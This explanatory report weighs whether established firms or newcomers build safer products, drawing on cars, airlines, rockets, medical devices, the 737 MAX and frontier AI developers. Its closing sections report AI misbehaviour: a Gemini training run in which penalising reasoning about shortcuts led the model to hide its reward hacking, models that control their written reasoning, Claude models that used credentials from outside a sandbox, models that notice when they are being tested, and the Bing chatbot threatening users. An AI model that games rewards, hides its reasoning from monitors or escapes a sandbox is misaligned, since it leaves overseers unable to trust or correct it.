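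The study covered the same market and years as Rhee's later study, in which good reputations did not steadily reduce recalls. The extra penalty may have been too small to change how firms built cars, or complacency may have offset its effect. The penalty could also tempt a reputable firm to delay a recall, though the results of Cavazos and colleagues suggest that this is not usual.

Airlines face a fairly small penalty for fatal accidents. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) describes a study of 62 fatal accidents on flights carrying passengers between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first day of trading after an accident, and insurance would typically have covered most of the direct cost.

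Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that new products were more likely to be recalled than established ones. A fair test would therefore compare a newcomer's first drug pump with an incumbent's first, not with the incumbent's established pumps. They also found that a firm's reputation could worsen the market's reaction to a recall, while the product's own reputation could soften it.

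### New airlines after deregulation

Data on fatal airline crashes avoid the main problem with recalls, because an airline can't choose whether to announce a fatal crash. In 1978 the US government began to lift its controls on fares and routes, and many new airlines started flying. Researchers who compared the safety of new and established airlines reached different conclusions.

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that passengers on the new jet airlines were about twelve times as likely to die on a given flight as passengers on the big established ones. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, recounts that Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones on accidents, near misses in the air, government inspections and maintenance spending. They could not show that the new airlines were less safe,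 and they found weak evidence that these airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Rose's review also includes a study by Evans and another by Oster and Zorn.

| Study | Years | Measure | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Risk of death per flight | About 12 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.90 against 0.22 |
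| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents | Higher, but not significantly |
| Evans | 1971–87 | All accidents | Less than half, other things equal |
| Savage | 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | 50% higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from which accidents each study counted. New airlines looked worse in fatal accidents, but in the 1980s studies they did not look clearly worse in accidents of all kinds. By Savage's figures, only about one in nine accidents on large American airlines in the mid-1990s was fatal, so an airline could have an ordinary overall accident rate and still have an unusually high rate of fatal accidents.

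Fatal accidents matter most, but there were very few of them. Rose notes that only 3 of the 19 new airlines in Barnett and Higgins's study had passenger deaths, in one accident each. With so few accidents, the new airlines' true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2.5 to 35 times that of the established airlines. Even 2.5 times is a real difference, but it describes the new airlines as a group, and 16 of them had no passenger deaths. An earlier study, *Airline Safety: Some Empirical Findings*, found that American airlines' accident records differed less than would be expected by chance alone.

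Other evidence suggests that experience did help. Using data on 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that those with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at new airlines and 0.16 at the biggest established ones.

Higher profits also seem to have made airlines safer. In Rose's data, a rise of five percentage points in an airline's profit margin went with a fall of more than 15% in its fatal accident rate the following year. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not hold for the largest. Savage cautions that most of the data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may simply have bought safer jets sooner.

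The researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, although each had previously flown within a single state. By the 1990s Savage was counting Southwest and America West as established. Reclassifying a successful newcomer as established adds its good record to that group and makes the remaining newcomers look worse.

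### First launches of new rockets

The strongest evidence that experience helps comes from rockets. A handbook from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the first flights of new orbital rockets around the world from 1980 to 2008. Developers that had never put a rocket into orbit failed on 13 of 16 first launches, compared with 7 of 24 for developers that had. If experience made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, was one of the 13 failures.

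The rocket data also suggest that a developer's record adds useful information to direct evidence about a rocket. Engineers often estimate a new rocket's reliability by combining the failure rates of its parts. The FAA found that these estimates were usually too optimistic, and that the flight history of developers with similar experience predicted failures far more accurately. In its hypothetical example, the estimated chance of failure is below 5% based on the rocket's parts, but near 75% based on flight history for a new developer's first two launches. The FAA calls the developer's experience the dominant factor in a new rocket's reliability and says inexperience often leads to design flaws and human error.

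This is a strong reason to consider a firm's record as well as its engineering analysis, but a weaker reason to trust a famous name, because the experience that counted was in launching rockets. The FAA's more recent draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, states that relevant experience should involve vehicles of a similar scale and technology. Experience with launch vehicles, for example, should not count towards a vehicle designed to re-enter the atmosphere. By that rule, sixty years of making industrial pumps would count for little towards a product used in a hospital.

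The draft also includes an example of how much newcomers can differ. It groups new operators by whether they had built a rocket before and whether their engine was a new design. One group failed in 10 of 14 attempts, while the others failed in 9 of 53.

These figures measure reliability rather than safety, since a rocket that falls into an empty sea hurts nobody.

### Medical devices that use AI

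*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) studied a new technology, covering 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of these devices had a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

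Companies listed on a stock exchange made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, according to MedTech Dive. Being listed is a poor measure of experience, since a listed company can be young and a private one old. Listed companies may also have more recalls because they sell more of each device and are better at detecting faults.

In the study, devices that makers had validated on past or new patients had fewer recalls. About 78% of the recalled devices from larger listed companies had no such validation, compared with about 40% of those from private companies. If that difference explains part of the gap in recalls, a regulator would learn more by asking whether a firm had validated its device on patients than by asking how large the firm was.

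### A study that would answer the question

None of these studies measures how safe incumbents and newcomers are after they enter a new technology. The car and airline studies compare firms within mature industries. The rocket developers' experience was in rockets, and the device study did not record manufacturers' earlier experience. None of the studies links a drug or device maker's earlier experience to injuries after approval.

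Klepper and Simons's television data come closest to the design needed, because they include every firm that entered and its earlier work in radio. A safety version would record each firm's failure rate in its old field, what buyers thought of it when it entered, and how similar the two fields were. It would then measure injuries per hour of use instead of market share, preferably from hospital or police records rather than the firms' own. It would also need to record how closely regulators inspected each firm, since Evans suspected that new airlines did well partly because the government watched them more closely.

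If 10% of incumbents and 20% of newcomers eventually caused a fatal accident, a researcher would need about 200 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few technologies have had that many makers, so the researcher would have to combine data from many technologies and compare firms only with others in the same one. The FDA's records of AI devices would be a reasonable place to start, because they already include each device's authorisation date and any recalls. The researcher would still have to find out what each maker did before and how many patients its device has treated.

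## Whether regulators and customers check trusted firms less

Suppose that 30% of the drug pump designs incumbents submit are unsafe, compared with 50% of newcomers' designs. A full review catches 80% of unsafe designs and a light review catches 40%. If the regulator gives every firm a full review, it will wrongly approve 6 of every 100 designs from incumbents and 10 of every 100 from newcomers. If it gives incumbents a light review because they are safer, it will wrongly approve 18 of every 100 of their designs, and a hospital would do better to buy from a newcomer.

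The incumbents' advantage disappears once the review of their designs catches less than two-thirds of the unsafe ones. The better the full review is, the less it can be relaxed for incumbents before they lose that advantage. If the full review caught 95% of unsafe designs, only 2.5 of every 100 newcomers' designs would be unsafe and still get through, and the review of incumbents would have to catch about 92% to preserve their advantage. A regulator can therefore be right that incumbents are safer and still put patients at risk by reviewing them less strictly.

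One argument for checking trusted firms less is that inspectors are few and should go where the risk is greatest. Suppose a regulator receives 100 designs from trusted firms and 100 from other firms, but has the staff for only 100 full reviews and 100 light ones.

| Who gets the full reviews | Unsafe incumbent designs approved | Unsafe newcomer designs approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 18 | 10 | 28 |
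| Half of each | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Incumbents | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Everyone, with more staff | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The reply is right only if the regulator is too short of staff to review everyone fully, spends the time it saves on newcomers, and has correctly judged which firms are riskier in the new field. Even then, it can fail because famous firms often sell more. If each incumbent's design reached twice as many patients as each newcomer's, a bad incumbent design would do more harm, so incumbents should get the full reviews even though their designs are safer.

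Regulators and customers sometimes check trusted firms less. NASA's managers admitted they may have watched Boeing less closely than SpaceX, and when Takata's inflators burst, Honda relied on Takata's explanations. But a firm can also escape scrutiny because nobody has the staff or the legal power to check it.

### How MCAS worked

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, half a century after the first 737. The new model had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose back down.

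1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which lowered the nose.
3. If the pilots raised the nose but the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could lower it again.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used the reading from only one. A faulty sensor could therefore make the software keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

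A faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but didn't mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

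Lion Air's reputation may have made the first 737 MAX crash easier to misread. The airline had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. That made it easy to blame the pilots, although the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash involved Ethiopian Airlines, which had a much better reputation, and experienced American pilots had praised its training. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days after that crash.

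### What the FAA had handed to Boeing

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private organisations. On the 737 MAX, Boeing employees made a large share of the decisions about whether the design met the rules. The FAA later asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine what had gone wrong. The experts, whose findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to expertise they lack. Commercial flying had become very safe under this system, with only one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

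The reviewers concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing first designed the software for a high-speed manoeuvre, then changed it to act at low speeds as well, which made it much more aggressive. Some of the certification documents still described the earlier version. A draft of the pilots' manual covered MCAS, but the final version left it out. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of what the software did. Boeing's reused design also had no extra safety margin for errors the analysis might have missed, unlike DuPont's reactor at Hanford.

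The House committee went further and found that Boeing "withheld crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it partisan. But the international reviewers, who had no stake in that dispute, also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS.

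The 737's age reduced scrutiny too. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, the FAA doesn't require it to reassess parts that the change doesn't affect. The 737 MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes. The FDA had made a similar allowance for the Therac-25 because it resembled older machines.

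It is harder to say whether the FAA checked less because it trusted Boeing. The committee blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The reviewers said that the FAA office responsible for Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the design. Both explanations could be true, since an agency that trusts a company is less likely to ask for more inspectors.

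Delegation was supposed to free the FAA's specialists to work on the riskiest parts of the aircraft. MCAS was one of those parts, but the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. A regulator that checks only some of a firm's work needs its own way of finding out where the dangers are.

### Had Boeing changed?

Boeing earned its reputation with earlier aircraft, and some of its critics think the company had changed by the time it built the 737 MAX. The House committee's history of the company has a section called "Merging Companies – Changing Cultures", and one of its closing observations is called "The Once Great Engineering Firm". The main merger was with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, twenty years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

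There is good evidence that Boeing's staff were under pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee's main findings included production pressure, a culture of concealment, and a conflict of interest for Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf. The international reviewers also heard of undue pressure on these employees, and recommended that the employees be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

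This evidence shows what Boeing was like in the 2010s, but not that it used to be better. To show a decline, a researcher would need a similar measure from before the merger, such as how often engineers in the 1980s felt pressure to approve something they doubted. The committee's report discusses a 2016 survey about undue pressure, but there may be nothing comparable from before the merger.

If Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf were under pressure to say yes, the FAA had reason to take back authority over some of these decisions, whether or not the pressure was new.

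### Approving the firm before the product

In 2017 the FDA began testing a plan to review trusted firms less. With its Software Precertification pilot, the agency wanted to find out whether it could assess a company's general practices once and then ask for less evidence about each product. The FDA thought its rules, which dated from 1976, were too slow for medical software, which companies update much more often than they redesign machines.

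FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the plan.

1. The FDA would appraise the company for "organizational excellence".
2. It would decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale.
3. If so, the product would get a shorter review than usual.
4. The company would monitor how the product performed in use.

Appraisers in the FDA's precertification pilot examined how companies worked rather than relying on their reputations. They interviewed engineers, security staff and customer service teams, and looked at records of complaints, defects and withdrawn updates. They identified 250 measures that companies used or could use. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) reports that evidence of how a company's processes worked over time was more informative than its written procedures alone.

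Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They included established drug and device makers, electronics companies new to medicine, and start-ups. The FDA limited the number to nine because a federal paperwork law requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more organisations for the same information.

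In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the scheme was "not practical to implement" under existing law, for several reasons.

- With only nine companies, and only one route to market available for the trial, there were too few products to test.
- Along that route, any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies it had never appraised.
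- It couldn't require participants to provide more information than the law already demanded, and what they volunteered was hard to compare.

The FDA also had problems unrelated to the law. It had not fixed its criteria in advance, so the first appraisals were too vague to support decisions about products. When its reviewers tried replacing some of the usual documents with a summary of the company's appraisal, brief summaries left them with more questions than answers. The FDA also found that an appraisal could not replace checks on a product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It had not yet found a reliable way to identify low-risk devices that could skip further review.

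The idea has merit where evidence is the same for everything a company makes, because the regulator can review that evidence once. Suppose a company submits ten products, and each review takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on the same company-wide processes. If the regulator instead spends 100 hours appraising those processes once and 60 hours on each product, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 700 without reducing any product-specific checks. The regulator could spend the other 300 hours on riskier products, or on checking that the company still follows the processes it showed the appraisers.

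The FDA's precertification trial can't show whether precertified companies' products would have been more dangerous, which is the most important question. The FDA compared its normal reviews with mock applications, and every real product still went through the usual process, which made the trial safe for patients.

### A sepsis alarm from a trusted supplier

Epic Systems sells the electronic record systems that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released software that used patients' records to warn staff of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine.

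Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays. The researchers ignored any warning that came after doctors had acted.

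| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases the software missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis | 12% |
| Cases it caught in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time | 183 (7%) |

A patient who set off an alert was less than twice as likely as the average patient to have sepsis. The researchers also found that if someone picked one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the patient with sepsis would have the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on the same measure.

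The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from when doctors intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The software had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Like the drug pump that resumed at its old rate, the software could meet its maker's specification and still do little for a patient whose illness nobody had noticed.

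Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the software. Epic also cited a Colorado study in which the software did better than a health system's existing warning score. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* quotes a spokesperson who said that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at one health system after it adopted the model. The software may not have caused the fall, because hospitals often improve their treatment of sepsis in other ways when they introduce an alarm.

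### Why hospitals bought it

Epic's reputation was only one possible reason for the popularity of its sepsis alarm. More than half of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records system, so the alarm was easy to add. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the Michigan researchers blamed the alarm's popularity on this convenience and on loose federal regulation. The news outlet STAT found that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms.

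Surveys give mixed evidence on whether hospitals check a familiar supplier less. In 2023, 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had tested their accuracy on their own patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that relied on their records supplier. The researchers thought this was because a hospital able to build a model was better able to test one, though the difference could also reflect misplaced trust in suppliers. They suggested that hospitals also skipped tests because of cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody required them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

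Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that customers of the biggest records supplier were more likely than other hospitals to test their models for accuracy and bias, which counts against the idea that customers check trusted firms less. They were also much more likely to use predictive AI at all (90% compared with 50%). Larger hospitals and members of hospital groups tested more as well, so the difference may reflect resources more than attitudes to the supplier. A better study would compare hospitals of similar size and skill, and measure how much each trusted its supplier before deciding what to test.

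### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the new version gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 82% to 92% of the time across the four systems, and it did better than the old version at all of them. Epic's own tests had given 83% to 86%, so this time independent researchers broadly confirmed its figures.

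False alarms are still common. When each health system set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The result also depends on how researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got 86% using each patient's highest score, but 62% judging every score separately. The second figure may be closer to the daily experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

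Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals checking the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had good reason, because the model reached 84% at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study. But the figure was 65% at another, so a hospital that hasn't tested the model on its own patients can't know which result to expect.

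## The records that frontier AI developers bring

Epic had been selling hospital software for decades when hospitals bought its sepsis alarm. Some frontier AI developers also have long records in other businesses, while others had sold nothing before AI.

### Where the developers came from

| Developer | Known for before frontier AI | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Web search, email and cloud computing | Incumbent |
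| Microsoft | Windows, Office and cloud computing | Incumbent |
| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | Incumbent |
| Meta | Social networks | Incumbent |
| Alibaba (China) | Online shopping and cloud computing | Incumbent |
| OpenAI | Nothing: it began as a research laboratory in 2015 | Newcomer |
| Anthropic | Nothing: former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 | Newcomer |
| xAI | Nothing: Elon Musk founded it in 2023 | Newcomer |
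| DeepSeek (China) | Nothing: a hedge fund set it up in 2023 | Newcomer |
| Z.ai (China) | Nothing: university researchers founded it in 2019 | Newcomer |

Some of these companies combine an established firm with a start-up's AI work. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up founded to build AI, in 2014 and merged its main AI research team into DeepMind in 2023. This makes Google a little like GM after it bought Cruise. Microsoft based its first frontier AI products on OpenAI's models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

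The incumbents in AI also differ from DuPont and Babcock & Wilcox, which already made explosives and boilers that could kill people. Google and Amazon have long records of reliability, but much less of a record of preventing deaths, because a search engine or shopping site that fails mostly just annoys people.

### Which old skills are useful

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways developers can keep a model's risks within limits. They can contain the model, using computer security to stop anyone from stealing it and the model from copying itself elsewhere. They can add safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring. If those are not enough, they need positive evidence that the model itself is safe.

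Cloud companies have spent decades on security, which matters because anyone who steals a trained model can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer can't recall it. Their security also matters for newcomers' models, since Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google. Companies that filter spam and abusive posts have done work somewhat like preventing the misuse of models. But nobody has long experience of showing that a model is safe, which includes checking whether it behaves differently when it is being tested, a check that older products such as search engines never needed.

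Experience running large services helps with some hazards. These companies usually release a change to a few users first and reverse it if something breaks. That works well for a chatbot that starts insulting people, but a reversal can't undo the theft of a model or take back weapon instructions that a user already has.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published to describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Six were incumbents: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. The six newcomers were Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere, Magic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

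| Part of the framework | Incumbents' average score | Newcomers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 19% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 16% | 18% |
| Treating risks, through security and safeguards | 20% | 21% |
| Governance | 19% | 26% |

The incumbents came closest to the newcomers in treating risks, where their old skills should help most. Microsoft had the third-best score for treating risks (28%) but tied for the worst score for identifying them (7%). One would expect roughly the same pattern from the pump maker, which knew how to build to a specification but might not notice what was missing from it.

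The governance scores are more surprising, because a large old company normally has auditors, a risk department and an experienced board, and its old habits should carry over easily here. Google DeepMind scored 12% and Meta 15%, compared with 49% for Anthropic. The incumbents may have good procedures that they didn't describe in these documents. With only six companies of each type, one or two unusual companies could also account for the gaps.

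A bad record may carry over as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, quotes a reviewer who called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues". The reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta and incidents in which its chatbots acted as sexual companions. A regulator who knew how Meta's social networks had treated children would have had good reason to ask about child safety before Meta released its chatbots. But families have also sued OpenAI, which had no social network, over suicides that they say its chatbot encouraged.

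### Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the Microsoft-hosted email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated and published its report in April 2024.

The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that someone had logged in. With it they could forge proof that they were any customer. The key dated from 2016 and was due to be retired in 2021. But replacing a key had caused a major outage, so that year Microsoft gave up this security precaution to keep its service reliable. It stopped replacing such keys by hand before it had an automatic system to do it.

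The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, using detailed activity logs that it had paid extra for. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key. By November it had told the board that it had no evidence for this explanation, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024.

The board blamed "a cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other large cloud providers had precautions Microsoft lacked. So established companies in the same business, with similar reputations for reliability, differed in security, the skill that matters most for protecting a model from theft.

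Microsoft accepted responsibility, and in May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features. The company assigned the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to the work. In June 2024 it postponed Recall, a feature that regularly takes screenshots, after researchers showed how easily an intruder could read them. But in July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, its file-sharing software, by getting around fixes Microsoft had released less than two weeks earlier.

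These events show that Microsoft could delay a product over security and that its fixes were sometimes incomplete, as Boeing's and Waymo's were. They aren't enough to tell whether its culture has improved overall. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so an equally independent follow-up review is less likely.

The board's report also can't show that newcomers are more secure. No comparable public inquiry has examined OpenAI or Anthropic, and an investigator with the same powers might find similar mistakes there.

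### A chatbot built for short questions

Microsoft faced its first big test in frontier AI in February 2023, when it added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Within ten days the chatbot had threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the system, and it limited each one to five exchanges. It relaxed the limit over the following months.

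People ask a search engine a few short questions, and Microsoft had not expected two-hour conversations. Its experience with search was little help, much as Babcock & Wilcox's experience with boilers did not prepare it for a leak from the top of a pressurizer.

Microsoft also skipped a review. It and OpenAI shared a safety board that was supposed to approve powerful new models before their release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

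The Bing chatbot did little serious damage, and its behaviour in 2023 is almost no evidence of how Microsoft's products behave now. The case is still useful because Microsoft had published principles for responsible AI and had the money to wait, yet it rushed the launch to catch up with Google in search. Microsoft had a famous name to protect, but it apparently cared more about the chance to win customers from Google.

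### Google's training error

In October 2026 Google reported a mistake in its own training. Developers often train a model by giving it tasks and rewarding high scores, and some models learn shortcuts that earn the score without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it and catch some of these shortcuts. In one training run, Google had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. Google used the case to explain why it doesn't normally apply such penalties. The report accompanied Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post on Google's newest model.

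The passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report gives the results.

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it never mentioned | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was improving. BP made a similar mistake when it took falling injury figures to mean its refineries were under control. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

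Google deserves some credit for publishing its error, because any AI developer can now check its own training for it. Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and never warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and tests by outsiders.

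The habit of publishing such errors may have carried over from Google's older business. Google's engineers developed site reliability engineering, which includes writing up every serious failure without blaming individuals. But Google risked little by admitting this error, because the run was small and Google says it was not part of any model it sells. Publishing a mistake that had reached customers would be stronger evidence of that habit.

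Google's recent record is also mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google was already an old company then, so its age can't explain why it disclosed so much more 18 months later. By then, California had begun to require large developers to publish how they manage risk, and public criticism may have helped too.

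Some hazards went unnoticed because nobody had a way to measure them. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could make the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. No test for this existed when Google released the model, and more experience with search engines would not have produced one.

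### A newcomer's name for caution

OpenAI and Anthropic have reputations too, even though they had no earlier business. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to put humanity's interests first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented their new company as more careful. A regulator might trust such a newcomer for its caution, as it might trust Google for its dependable services, and could be wrong for the same reasons.

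Caution of this kind has a very short track record. Anthropic has sold its models to the public since March 2023. Even if none has caused a catastrophe, we can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 15 months (by the rule of three). Future models will also differ from past ones.

The sacrifices companies have made for safety are better evidence, because a company that cared only about appearing safe could have made smaller ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model do what people intend). It had also stopped the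 general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

But the delay is small compared with the risks that Anthropic describes. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The chief executive also announced the delay himself. A delay that junior staff had asked for and he had opposed would be a stronger test of a safety culture.

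Anthropic has weakened some of its promises. Its earlier policy committed it to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta weakened similar commitments, so neither a long-established reputation nor a reputation for caution kept companies from weakening their promises.

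Anthropic also knows less about how customers use its products than people might expect from its reputation. The institute reports that journalists asked Amodei whether Anthropic's model had played a part in an American military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, and that such a use would not have broken the company's rules because a human made the final decision. Usage rules are a weak safeguard if the company can't find out whether customers follow them.

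OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. The institute's reviewers rated its testing for dangerous abilities the broadest of any company's. But OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Its leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, though such a group is most useful when the leaders disagree with it.

### What the companies report about themselves

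Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

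This looks like a large improvement, but the model also mentioned more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If the model acts more safely when its reasoning mentions a test, 3.1% is too low an estimate for ordinary use.

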